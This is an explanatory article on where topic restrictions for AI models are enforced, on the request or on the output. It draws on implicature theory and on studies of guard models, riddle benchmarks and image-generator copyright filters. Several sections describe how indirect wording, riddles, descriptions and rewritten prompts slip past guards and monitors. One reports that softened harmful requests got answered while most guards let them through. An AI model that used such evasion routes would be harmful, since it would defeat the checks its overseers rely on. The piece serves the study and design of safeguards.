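# Should Restrictions Apply to What a Model Is Asked or What It Says?

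## What does a rule against a topic forbid?

Companies that develop language and image models restrict what the models may discuss, reveal or help with. Many restrictions concern dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Others protect a secret or a film studio's character, and a few are only about style. A *restricted concept* is what such a rule should keep out of a conversation, whatever words people use for it. A developer can look for the concept in the user's request, in the model's answer, or in the two read together. The choice matters most when somebody conveys the concept without naming it, as in a riddle, an idiom or a fill-in-the-blank sentence.

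In April 2026, a style rule for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, became briefly famous. OpenAI gives the model inside Codex instructions that come before anything the user types. Willison (2026) published a line from the instructions for GPT-5.5 that forbids the model to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the creature is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the line appears twice in the document OpenAI posted on GitHub.

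OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the problem to a training reward. ChatGPT users could choose from several personalities, and the instructions for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for playful language. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rewards some of a model's outputs, which makes similar outputs more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the score designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread beyond Nerdy, with mentions rising by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. A search of GPT-5.5's later training data found many more goblins, which probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI withdrew the personality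 in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company used an instruction to curb the mentions.

The instruction restricts only what the model writes, so users may still type "goblin". But its exception depends on the request, so nobody can tell from an answer alone whether it breaks the rule. "Goblins run it" is a violation in a reply about a database but acceptable in a reply about Harry Potter. The instruction also covers more than the model's verbal habit. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further verbal tics but found most uses of "frog" legitimate. Because frogs are animals, the instruction covers them too, and even legitimate mentions are allowed only under the exception.

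### Saying a thing and conveying it

In the narrow sense, a text *mentions* goblins when it contains the word, which makes mentions easy to count. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how habits learned in fine-tuning carry over between contexts, includes a training set designed to make a model mention goblins. The researchers had a small model answer 10,000 ordinary user messages under an instruction always to include a goblin, and kept only the responses containing the word "goblin". In one example, a user asks the time in Perth, and the reply digresses into "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". A *name filter* likewise searches a text for listed words and flags any it finds. OpenAI published something close to one for users who wanted the goblins back, a command that deletes every line containing "goblins" from Codex's instructions before starting it.

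People convey much that no such search would find. The standard account is *Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher H. P. Grice. In his example, A asks B how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank. B replies that the friend is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and "hasn't been to prison yet". B has conveyed that the friend might be tempted to steal, though B has said only that he has not been to prison. Grice called this kind of suggestion an *implicature*, something that a speaker conveys without saying it and that the hearer works out from context.

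The remark about prison looks irrelevant, but A has no reason to think that B has stopped cooperating in the conversation. It becomes relevant if B thinks the friend is potentially dishonest. B knows that A can see this and does nothing to stop A from thinking it, so B must intend A to think it, or at least be willing to let A do so. To work out what B means, A needs much more than the string of letters available to a name filter: the meanings of the words, the identity of the people they refer to, the assumption that speakers cooperate, the setting, some background knowledge about banks and prisons, and the belief that B shares all of it.

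Grice also observed that rewording a remark usually preserves its implicature, because the implicature depends on what the speaker said and only sometimes on how they said it. A filter that blocks one wording therefore leaves others that convey the same thing. In another of his examples, A speaks obscurely to B in front of a child, hoping that B will understand and the child will not. A name filter can similarly miss a reference that a reader would understand.

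Strictly, Grice's term "implicature" applies only to statements. Most of what people type to a model is a question or a command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* says his definition excludes these, though they convey things in similar ways. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Implicature* record a wider usage, from the philosopher Braun, that includes them and so fits requests to a model. In the example there, someone who is asked "How do you feel?" answers "How do I look?" to mean that he feels terrible.

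Indirect reference and cloze prompts also matter for rules about topics. *Indirect reference* means identifying something by description or association instead of by name. If Ed remarks that the largest planet is a gas giant, then in Grice's strict sense of "say" he hasn't said that Jupiter is one, only implicated it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Similarly, "the creatures who run the wizards' bank" refers to goblins without naming them. A *cloze prompt* is a sentence with a gap for the model to fill. The sender doesn't even have to describe the missing word, because the model supplies it from the surrounding words and its memory of the original text.

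There is also no sharp line between what a remark conveys and what it doesn't. In an example from *Conversational Implicatures* (Unger and Buschmeier, 2025), Peter offers Mary coffee and she replies that she does not want "energizing drinks" at this time of day. Peter assumes that coffee is an energizing drink and concludes that she is declining. The same reasoning suggests, less strongly, that she would refuse a cola and, even more weakly, peppermint tea. Unger and Buschmeier describe implicatures as ranging gradually from strong to weak. Anyone who writes a rule against everything a text conveys about coffee, or goblins, has to choose a cut-off in that range, and the theory does not supply one.

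### One rule, five exchanges

The table covers four requests and, for contrast, the reply about the time in Perth. The first user asks what a goblin is. The second asks for the missing word in Ralph Waldo Emerson's "A foolish consistency is the ___ of little minds", which is "hobgoblin". The third asks who runs the wizards' bank in Harry Potter (goblins do), and the fourth asks for the idiom about an obvious problem that nobody mentions ("the elephant in the room"). The table's name filters search for "goblin", and its concept-level rule flags any exchange that conveys the idea of goblins in any way.

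| Request | Answer | Name filter on the question | Name filter on the answer | Concept-level rule against goblins | Codex rule as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is a goblin? | A description of goblins | Objects | Objects | Objects | Allows |
| Emerson's missing word | "Hobgoblin" | Allows | Objects only if it searches inside words | Doubtful | Allows |
| Who runs the wizards' bank? | Goblins | Allows | Objects | Objects | Allows |
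| The idiom about an obvious problem | "The elephant in the room" | Allows | Allows | Allows | Probably allows |
| What time is it in Perth? | A reply with goblin wisdom | Allows | Objects | Objects | Objects |

The filter on the question flags only users who name the subject openly. The filter on the answer works better on the bank's riddles, because a riddle doesn't name its concept but a correct solution usually does. It loses that advantage if the model describes the concept instead of naming it.

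Emerson's line is awkward for every column but the first and the last. A filter that looks for "goblin" as a whole word misses "hobgoblin", while one that searches inside words catches it. The concept-level rule is harder to apply, because a hobgoblin is a kind of goblin but Emerson meant a needless fear, not a creature. The elephant raises the same difficulty for a rule that covers all animals, as the Codex rule does. It seems more natural to count the elephant as relevant, since the user asked for the idiom and the idiom contains one, but a reader could insist that it is not "unambiguously" relevant to a question about a problem people avoid.

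On that reading, the Codex rule permits all four answers and forbids only the digression about Perth, which is what OpenAI wanted. But the exception works only as well as the model understands hints. The question about the bank doesn't show that goblins are relevant unless you know who runs the bank, so the model has to solve the riddle before it can tell whether the rule lets it give the solution.

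### What the rule is for

The correct verdict depends on why the developer wanted the restriction. Four purposes are common, and a correct answer to a riddle is a failure under some of them and good service under others.

The rule in Codex is meant to suppress a word. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, finds similar lists elsewhere. The instructions for Mistral's agent Vibe ban "robust", "elegant" and "seamless", and one of OpenCode's prompts bans the opening "Got it". Breaking such a rule does harm by annoying the reader. A student who asks for Emerson's missing word has no reason to be annoyed at getting it, so a sensible word rule allows the answer, though an absolute ban would not. The party game Taboo has an absolute ban. A player has to convey a word without saying it, so even a clue that gives the word away is allowed.

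Secrets work differently, because the model has to hide a fact rather than a word. Suppose a game instructs a model to guard the password "goblin". The model can safely say that goblins run the wizards' bank in Harry Potter, as long as it doesn't reveal that "goblin" is the password. If a player asks whether the password names the creatures who run that bank, a truthful "yes" loses the game, even though the reply doesn't contain the word. The model can also lose by talking about every creature except goblins. A filter that screens answers for the word "goblin" would therefore block the harmless reply about the bank and allow the "yes" that reveals the password.

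Some developers guard their models' standing instructions in this way. Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, describes GPT-5 as very resistant to sharing a hidden set of instructions, and relays a report that xAI's Grok 4 Heavy declined to show its own. When asked whether its instructions forbade this, Grok answered "Yes". If that was true, the answer disclosed part of the instructions without quoting them. Willison later added that the refusal might have been a display bug, so the episode is poor evidence about xAI's policy, but it does show that a one-word answer can disclose information.

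A rule meant to prevent a likeness has to apply to the picture itself. A studio that owns a cartoon character may object when an image generator draws him, but it loses nothing when a language model writes his name to solve a riddle. A request that doesn't name the character, such as one for a yellow sponge in square trousers who lives under the sea, may still produce a copy. Enforcing the rule therefore requires comparing images, because the words in a request or an output are at best a clue.

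The remaining purpose is to withhold help with harm, and an answer fails that purpose if it enables someone to do harm. Solving a riddle whose answer is the name of a poison is ordinarily no failure, because any encyclopedia prints the name. Giving working instructions would be a failure even if they never named the product. Developers also tend to put this kind of rule somewhere other than the prompt. *Harness Engineering* found no instruction to refuse harmful requests in any of the eleven agents' prompts, including the Codex prompt in which OpenAI warned the model about pigeons. The only similar passages concern operational risks, such as destructive commands and leaked credentials. The agents' makers leave misuse, including requests about weapons, to the model's training and to whatever checks the model's provider runs.

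### Where a rule can act and how it can fail

A developer can apply a rule in five places. *Input-side enforcement* checks, blocks or rewrites the request before the model answers. A rule can also act on the model itself, through training or written instructions like the one in Codex. *Output-side enforcement* checks or constrains the text or image the model produces. An *exchange classifier* is a model that reads the request and answer together and scores whether the pair breaks a rule. *Intent-based enforcement* works at the level of the account, where a user's earlier requests or proven identity can help the developer judge why the person is asking.

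The Codex rule acts on the model, which can see both the request and its own draft, so it can in principle apply the exception. A separate check on the answer alone could not, because it couldn't tell the Perth case from the Harry Potter one. But nothing compels the model to follow an instruction. *Harness Engineering* concludes that prompt text is "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism", based on an instruction in OpenCode which says that the model will get an error if it edits a file it has not read, although the code contains no such check.

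Whether a rule applies to questions or answers, it can go wrong in two ways. A *miss* lets through something the rule should have stopped, as when a user asks for the time and gets goblin wisdom. *Over-blocking* stops something harmless, such as an answer to a child who asks what goblins are. The same decision can be correct or wrong depending on the rule's purpose, and the harm from an error also varies widely. A stray goblin in Codex wastes a few seconds of a programmer's attention, which hardly justifies any refusals. A developer who fears that an answer could help someone build a weapon will accept many more needless refusals to avoid one miss. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, even in trivial cases. Adding "hobgoblin" to a filter on answers catches a word it had missed, but also blocks Emerson's line about "the hobgoblin of little minds" when a student asks for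 it.

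## How well do models understand riddles, hints and indirect requests?

Suppose a developer wants to keep goblins out of a conversation and has a separate model, often a smaller one, check each request before the main model answers. The checker is the *guard*, and the main model is the *guarded model*. A user might then hint at goblins by asking "Who runs the wizards' bank?", which only works if the guarded model can recognize the Harry Potter reference. If it can't, the question does no harm, even if the guard lets it through. If both models can solve the riddle, the guard has a chance to block it. Hints are dangerous when the guarded model can decode them and the guard can't, because the guard then treats the riddle as a harmless question about a bank and passes it to a model that can answer it.

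A developer can therefore weaken a rule just by improving the guarded model. If the new model solves more riddles but the guard stays the same, more hints get through. This argument assumes that guards understand fewer hints than the models they protect, and that a guard will act on a hint it understands, but neither assumption is obviously true.

### From yes-or-no hints to everyday conversation

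In 2022 most language models were poor at implicature, meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested them on 600 short exchanges. In one, Esther invites Juan to her party on Friday, and Juan replies that he has to work. The researchers wrote out each exchange twice, ending one version with "which means no" and the other with "which means yes". For most models, they counted an item as correct if the model gave the right version the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

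Without worked examples, no model trained only to predict text scored above 61%, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 57.7%. The one model given extra training on dialogue did no better, at 53.4%. Training on tasks in which every example came with its own instruction did help. Four OpenAI models trained this way scored between 70% and 73%, and GPT-4 scored about 82%. GPT-4 matched people when prompted to reason step by step. So the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant also seems to make it better at understanding hints, and a developer can't easily do the first without the second.

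Later tests are harder. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, found that the strongest models match people on standard cases, such as "some" implying "not all", but that models struggle to do better than chance on hints taken from real conversations. Models also often picked the right meaning even when the researchers withheld the context or the remark, so part of their score may come from picking what is usually true.

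Models also do worse than people at understanding indirect requests. In *DRInQ* (2026), Arai and Ren give a model a question and a scene, and ask it to choose among five possible meanings. For example, a timid guest who asks a host beside an open, draughty window "Don't you feel cold?" wants the window closed. On 400 hard items, twelve models scored between 45% (GPT-5 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model tested) and 67% (OpenAI's o3), while people averaged 88%. Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because people and models disagreed on them, so the gap is probably narrower on ordinary questions.

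The models in that test often chose a stronger reading than the scene supported, and a guard that did the same would block innocent requests. For example, when an older sibling offered to carry some shopping, one model took this to mean "You clearly can't handle that by yourself".

Some hints depend on things outside the text. *VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) paired 1,677 images with remarks that make sense as requests only to someone who can see the picture, and found that models understood them far less well than people did. Even a capable guard can't reliably decode such hints if it reads only the text.

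Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these tests, so the scores probably understate what the best guarded models now understand.

### Remembered riddles and new ones

A model that solves a famous riddle may be remembering the answer rather than working it out. It reveals the restricted concept in both cases, but the difference matters to whoever trains the guard, because they can collect familiar riddles in advance but not new ones.

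Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (*The Riddle Riddle*, 2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles to separate memory from reasoning. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine models got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered riddles, while people got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Most of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from inventing a trick.

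The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to fail the altered version. This is good evidence of recall, though no model had its extended reasoning mode switched on. *CresOWLve* (2026), a benchmark of creative problem-solving, provides similar evidence. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered some questions correctly in Russian but not in English, probably because the Russian versions were in its training data.

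Models do not rely on recall alone, however. *Reasoning or Memorization* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested them on *xiehouyu*, two-part Chinese sayings. The first part is a riddle, and the speaker can leave out the second. "Confucius moves house" means that somebody keeps losing, because Confucius would have nothing to move but books, and "book" and "lose" sound the same in Chinese. Linguistics students wrote new sayings that no model could have seen. The table compares these with little-known dictionary sayings that also depend on a pun. Each item offered four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

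| Solver | Little-known sayings | New sayings |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek had evidently memorized many of the dictionary's sayings, since its score fell by 31 points on the new ones. Gemini's score didn't fall, so it was working out what the sayings meant, and it did so better than native speakers. Qwen2.5-7B, which at seven billion parameters is about the size of many guard models, scored barely above chance on both the dictionary's sayings and the new ones.

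The contrast is even sharper when the model has to produce the answer itself. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,191 original riddles from 62 communities in 51 languages. In one, the solver must name "the German 9/11". This requires reading the date in German order, as 9 November, and recalling that Germans call the day *Schicksalstag*, the day of fate. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.4% correct, while no model with eight billion parameters or fewer got more than 10.4%.

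Those two figures give a rough size for the dangerous region. At least 69% of the riddles were ones that Gemini solved and the best small model didn't, even if Gemini also solved every riddle the small model did. This is only an illustration, because the small models were general-purpose and a guard might find a riddle suspicious without solving it. A model's size is also an imperfect guide to how well it solves riddles. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 39.6%, while two versions of Apertus, which has 70 billion, scored 15.2% and 19.6%. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that smaller models' readings of implied meaning were further from people's overall, but one of them, Mistral 7B, did fairly well on remarks that express a feeling.

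Models can also miss answers when a riddle has several good ones. *Riddle Quest* (Parasa, Diwan and Srinivasa, 2026), a small case study, asked a model for every answer that fitted each of 20 riddles. On average, the model found 56% of the answers on the study's list, and only 30–45% for metaphorical and poetic riddles. It often gave a single answer. A guard that did the same could settle on a harmless answer while the model it guards gave the restricted one.

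### Guards on implied and coded language

Hate speech is the best-studied test of how guards handle implied meaning, because a writer can demean a group without using a slur. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five systems on about 140 such statements in each of eleven languages. They also included harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The table shows four of the systems, and its last column gives the share of harmless English sentences each wrongly flagged.

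| System | Missed, English | Missed, Arabic | Missed, Hindi in Latin script | Harmless flagged, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 60.7% | 100% | 100% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% | 26.2% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% | 60.7% |

PolyGuard looks best in the earlier columns, but the last column shows that it misses little partly because it flags so much. A fairer measure is how often a system gives a hateful statement a higher score than a similar but harmless one, where chance is 50%. Averaged over nine of the languages, the small Qwen3Guard did this 65% of the time and both larger guards 81%. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, none of the three exceeded 59%, though PolyGuard's training covered both languages. Native speakers could usually understand the hints, classifying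 86% of the Arabic items and 92% of the Hindi ones correctly.

The guards' makers designed them to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech, and two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety systems. But the pattern across languages in these results is too large for either fact to explain.

Guard makers often cover more languages by machine-translating English safety data, as Sabadin and colleagues note, but translation may not be enough. When Nguyen and colleagues translated riddles from five of the hardest communities into English, models closed only about a fifth of the gap to communities with plenty of text online. Closing the rest presumably requires knowledge of the place. The models that guards protect also lack this knowledge, and none scored above 22% on riddles in Lumasaba, spoken in Uganda, or Mongondow, spoken in Indonesia. A guard has less to stop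 in those languages because the model it protects rarely understands what is meant. Yet across the eight hardest communities, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 43%, while the median model scored between 0% and 9%. A guard trained mainly on English is most vulnerable in languages like these, which only the strongest models can partly understand.

Coded language is harder still, because its users choose words that outsiders will take at face value. A *dog whistle* is a phrase with an innocent ordinary meaning and a second, often hateful, meaning for insiders. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, describes earlier work in which a model explained dog whistles better when the prompt defined "dog whistle". The model evidently had some of the knowledge but didn't always apply it without the definition.

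Small models can outperform larger ones on some measures. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) compared how well models spot coded language in Chinese online reviews. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best overall balance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most. But when Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, flagged a review, it was right more often than any of the others.

Guards also flag innocent phrases. In an older test that Sabadin and colleagues cite, four moderation models correctly judged only about 18–40% of cases in which members of a targeted group used slurs among themselves in a friendly way. Written rules can add to the confusion. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) points out that the hate-speech policy for Google's guard ShieldGemma explicitly prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a group, so a friendly slur is both prohibited and permitted. Test data can also be wrong. The error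 analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another guard, found "wipe out the competition" labelled as harmful. It also found that the guard missed requests that implied harm without the usual keywords.

### Guard and guarded model on the same requests

No published study seems to have given the same riddles to a guard and the model it protects and scored both on solving them. Two related experiments that share some authors come closest, and both complicate the argument.

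Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested guards on instructions to a kitchen robot. The task was always ordinary, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl, but the reason given could be harmful, such as making a dog sick. When the instruction only implied the harm, human annotators recognised it in 82% of cases, while three guards flagged 0–6%. When the instruction stated the harm bluntly, the guards flagged 92–98%. The study is small, with 51 reasons and five tasks, but it shows that in this case the guarded model doesn't need to understand the hint to carry out the request. One of the two robot models completed harmful and harmless requests equally often, because the instruction named the action openly and hid only the purpose.

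In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Karne worded 647 harmful requests three ways, from indirect to blunt, and gave them to a guarded model, Gemma-4-31B, and to four guards. In eight attempts at each version, Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests at least once, but only 12 of the blunt ones. The guards, each set to flag 1% of ordinary messages, caught 15–59% of the indirect versions and 76–99% of the blunt ones. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt but answered when softer, each guard let through between 153 and 321.

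Model size can't explain this result, though it looks like the predicted gap in understanding. The guard that let through only 153 has 120 billion parameters, about four times as many as Gemma. Karne found that Gemma's internal signal of harm also weakened as the wording softened. Gemma understood the requests well enough to answer them, and it gave harmful answers to 86% of those 344. But like the guards, it had come to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm.

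Retraining supports the view that the guard could already recognise most of these requests but had not learned to act on them. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard at first caught 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. After training on other harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 98% but also flagged 16% of harmless requests phrased indirectly. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data cut those false alarms to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests. However, the retrained guard also flagged 9% of harmless questions containing words like "kill", up from 0.4%.

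Karne's requests were all single messages in English that used softer wording but no puzzles. Training a guard on different wordings can teach it to use what it has already learned, but is unlikely to help it interpret a reference to the wizards' bank if it never learned who runs the bank.

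## What happens when the rule is applied to the question?

The simplest place to enforce a rule is the request. A name filter is the crudest method, but it needs no model, and anyone can see why it blocked a request. A *topic classifier* is a model trained on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. It scores each new request, and the developer blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Anthropic's safeguards against weapons questions have included one. A topic classifier can flag a request that contains no listed word, but only if it has learned to connect that wording with the topic. In *prompt rewriting*, a language model replaces the request with a version that follows the rules instead of blocking it, and the main model sees only the new version. For example, a request for a picture of Nintendo's Mario might become a request for a picture of a different plumber.

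Applying the rule to the request takes little computation, especially compared with generating an image. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that four image models took between 5 and 36 seconds to make one picture on two high-end graphics processors, whereas searching a sentence for a name takes a tiny fraction of a second. Blocking the request also means there is no forbidden picture to leak.

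Checking the request can also catch an aim the answer wouldn't reveal. In Karne and Balaji's robot experiment, the guards usually caught harmful reasons when users stated them bluntly. Nobody could have learned those reasons by watching the robot.

Blocking by name works fairly well when users give the name. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested fourteen image generators in March 2026. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused about 80% of the requests that named a celebrity, character or brand. Most of the requests that got through were for logos, and adding a long description after the name didn't help other requests get through.

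### Fifty characters with and without their names

He and colleagues studied what happens when the user leaves out the name. They counted how many of 50 popular characters, including Mario, Batman and Elsa, appeared in the pictures, according to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. They also measured consistency with the request, meaning whether the picture still showed the general kind of thing the user wanted. Without this second measure, a system that refused every request would look perfect. For Mickey Mouse, the general kind of thing was "a cartoon mouse", and the consistency score was the probability that another model would answer "yes" when asked if the picture showed one.

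GPT-4V agreed with the majority of six human judges, who were also the study's authors, on 82.5% of 200 pictures. Since it misjudged about one picture in six, small differences between the counts mean little.

Most of the experiments used Playground v2.5, an older open image model. When the prompt was a character's name, the model produced about 30 of the 50 characters, or 60%. When the prompt was a 60-word description without the name, He and colleagues report that the model still produced about 48%, although their appendix gives an average of 21 characters, or 42%. Even five keywords produced about 20 characters. The best keywords were those that appeared most often with the name in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images used to train image models. The keywords "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Mario. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked requests that named a character but still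 drew some of the characters from descriptions.

Misspelling the name worked much less well. When He and colleagues replaced one random letter in each name, Playground produced only 8 of the characters. A misspelt name may get past a list, but the image model usually fails to recognise it too. A description is more of a problem because it gets past the list and the model can still produce the character from it.

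### Rewriting and negative prompts

He and colleagues imitated the rewriting step in DALL·E by giving GPT-4 instructions that users had apparently extracted from OpenAI's system. The instructions prohibited naming or describing copyrighted characters, even indirectly. When the original prompt was a character's name, rewriting cut the number of characters detected from about 30 to 14.

One rewritten prompt for Mario suggests why the number didn't fall further. GPT-4 had replaced his name with a description of a middle-aged man "of Italian descent" with a red shirt, blue overalls, a bushy moustache and a red cap, from which an image model could easily produce Mario. On average, the rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained 0.67 of its five strongest keywords, compared with 0.39 for those that didn't.

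He and his colleagues then added a *negative prompt*, which lists what the picture should not contain. The image models in the study start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, the model makes one prediction for the prompt and another for the negative prompt, then moves the picture towards the first and away from the second. The table shows the effect on Playground v2.5. The ten keywords are closely associated with the particular character.

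| Prompt | Negative prompt | Characters detected, out of 50 | Consistency with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Character's name | "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 0.74 |
| Character's name | The name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewritten | None | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten | "Copyrighted character" | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten | The name and ten keywords | 4.3 | 0.81 |

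The combination in the last row worked much better than either method alone, with no loss of consistency. It also cut detections to between 2 and 5 on three other image models, but only from 28 to 11 on a video model.

Using the general phrase "copyrighted character" as a negative prompt didn't help at all. The negative prompt has to describe the particular character, so the system needs to know which character the user's request would produce. This is easy if the user typed "Mario", but if the user only described Mario, the system must work out who is meant before it can block him. In a footnote, He and colleagues concede this and say that they assumed some way of identifying the character.

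In an appendix, He and colleagues tested whether the assumption was reasonable, using 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary image prompts. A language model, asked whether each prompt resembled any copyrighted character, caught 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. A search that compared each prompt with a database of character descriptions caught 91.3% and wrongly flagged 4.4%. They conclude that building such a detector is relatively easy.

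This seems too optimistic. The test used ordinary prompts chosen because they were unlikely to raise copyright problems, so it is weak evidence about borderline requests, such as one for a plumber who isn't Mario. Even at the measured rate, a service that received a million ordinary requests a day would wrongly flag about 33,000 of them. The language model also only had to detect whether a prompt resembled a character, not identify which one. Even correct identification isn't enough, because with the right name in the negative prompt, the 60-word descriptions still produced about 10 characters, down from 21.

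A developer could instead tell the model to invent something new. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) adds instructions to use different colours and "fantastical clothing" so that the result is legally distinct from the original. The instructions don't depend on the character, but the method adds them to the character's name or to keywords for a known character, so the paper doesn't show that they would work on a user's own description.

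### Image generators in 2026

Hoag and colleagues tested fourteen newer generators, and the results suggest that commercial services still handle unnamed subjects much less strictly than named ones. A language model wrote descriptions and keyword lists for 201 characters, celebrities and logos without naming them. On average, the generators refused only 7–8% of these prompts, and 27–28% of the prompts produced recognisable intellectual property. Three of the fourteen were open models that refused nothing, so the eleven commercial ones must have refused about 9–10% on average.

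Refusal rates varied widely among the commercial services. Across named and unnamed prompts, Stability AI's models each refused about 1%, while Amazon's Titan refused about half. Refusal rates also didn't match the risk very well. Prompts for more popular subjects produced recognisable images 1.7 times as often as prompts for less popular ones, but the generators refused them only 1.2 times as often.

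Outsiders can't easily tell what triggered a refusal. According to Hoag and colleagues, Google says it checks both prompts and images for celebrities, while OpenAI's document on DALL·E 3 lists five safeguards but mentions intellectual property only under prompt rewriting. Some refusals of prompts that contain no names may therefore come from a check on the image. Amazon's Titan refused 60-word descriptions about 1.5 times as often as 30-word ones. A filter that only matched names would refuse both equally often, so Amazon presumably also checks either the meaning of the request or the finished image.

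*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, separates cases where the system returns an error or nothing from cases where the model writes a refusal. An error may not show whether the system blocked the prompt or the picture, because both could produce the same one. GPT-5 gave harmful output less often than Gemini 2.5 in that test, mainly because of refusals. None of the open-source models showed any sign of a working filter.

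The 27–28% figure is a rough estimate. Hoag and colleagues used an automatic detector that was right about only 67.7% of the images in a separate test, and it tended to find intellectual property where there was none. It also counted any recognisable character or brand, even if the prompt described a different one. In the other direction, they note that a filter may have recognised a language model's descriptions more easily than a person's, which would make the refusal rate too high. The researchers work for Sony, which owns many characters.

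### Prompts that name nobody, in court

Some prompts produce a protected character even though they neither name nor describe one. In a complaint against the image generator Midjourney, Disney and Universal (2025) allege that the prompt "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man and that the word "Pixar" alone produced Sulley, the blue monster from *Monsters, Inc.* Warner Bros. sued Midjourney a few months later with similar examples. IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney's Copyright Infringement is 'Systematic' and 'Willful'* (2025) quotes a prompt from that complaint, "classic comic book superhero battle".

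The studios chose these examples, so they don't show how often such a prompt produces a protected character. To find out, Midjourney has asked the court to make the studios disclose every prompt they tried, including those that produced nothing objectionable (Syzov, 2026, *Midjourney*).

If the allegations are true, checking requests has a limit that a better guard wouldn't remove. Someone who asks who runs the wizards' bank is thinking of goblins, and a good enough guard can detect that. But someone who types "Superhero fight scene" may not care which superheroes appear. The image model added Spider-Man, so the request contains no hidden reference to him for a guard to find. To prevent this by acting only on the request, Midjourney would have to refuse or rewrite every request for a superhero, or put a long list of famous superheroes in the negative prompt.

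Disney and Universal argue that Midjourney could do much more to prevent infringement. They say it already blocks prompts for violence and nudity, and that other services either refuse prompts likely to produce infringing images or screen the images before showing them. Commentary from Georgetown Law notes that Midjourney users don't need to describe a character, since they can just type "Yoda".

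Warner Bros. also alleges that Midjourney at first stopped its video service from animating many pictures of the studio's characters, then dropped the restriction and promised users "fewer blocked jobs". A user whose innocent video had been blocked might well welcome the change, but Warner Bros. sees it as permission to copy.

Midjourney's defence is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some unlicensed copying. According to Cyprus Mail's *Warner Bros sues Midjourney over AI use of copyrighted characters* (2025), the company told the court that copyright "does not confer absolute control" over the use of a work. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the company also argues that studios training their own models on other people's work would be evidence that the industry considers the practice fair.

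The studios' main claim is that Midjourney itself copies their characters. Their alternative claim is that it contributes to copying by its users. The examples without names seem to fit the main claim better, since a user who types "Superhero fight scene" hasn't chosen Spider-Man. However, Luxi He and colleagues warn that even someone who uses generic keywords might be liable for the result.

PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney asked the court in July 2026 to rule for it on the contributory claim, citing a recent Supreme Court decision, and that the request was still pending in October. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied that the decision doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

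### Harmless requests that look harmful

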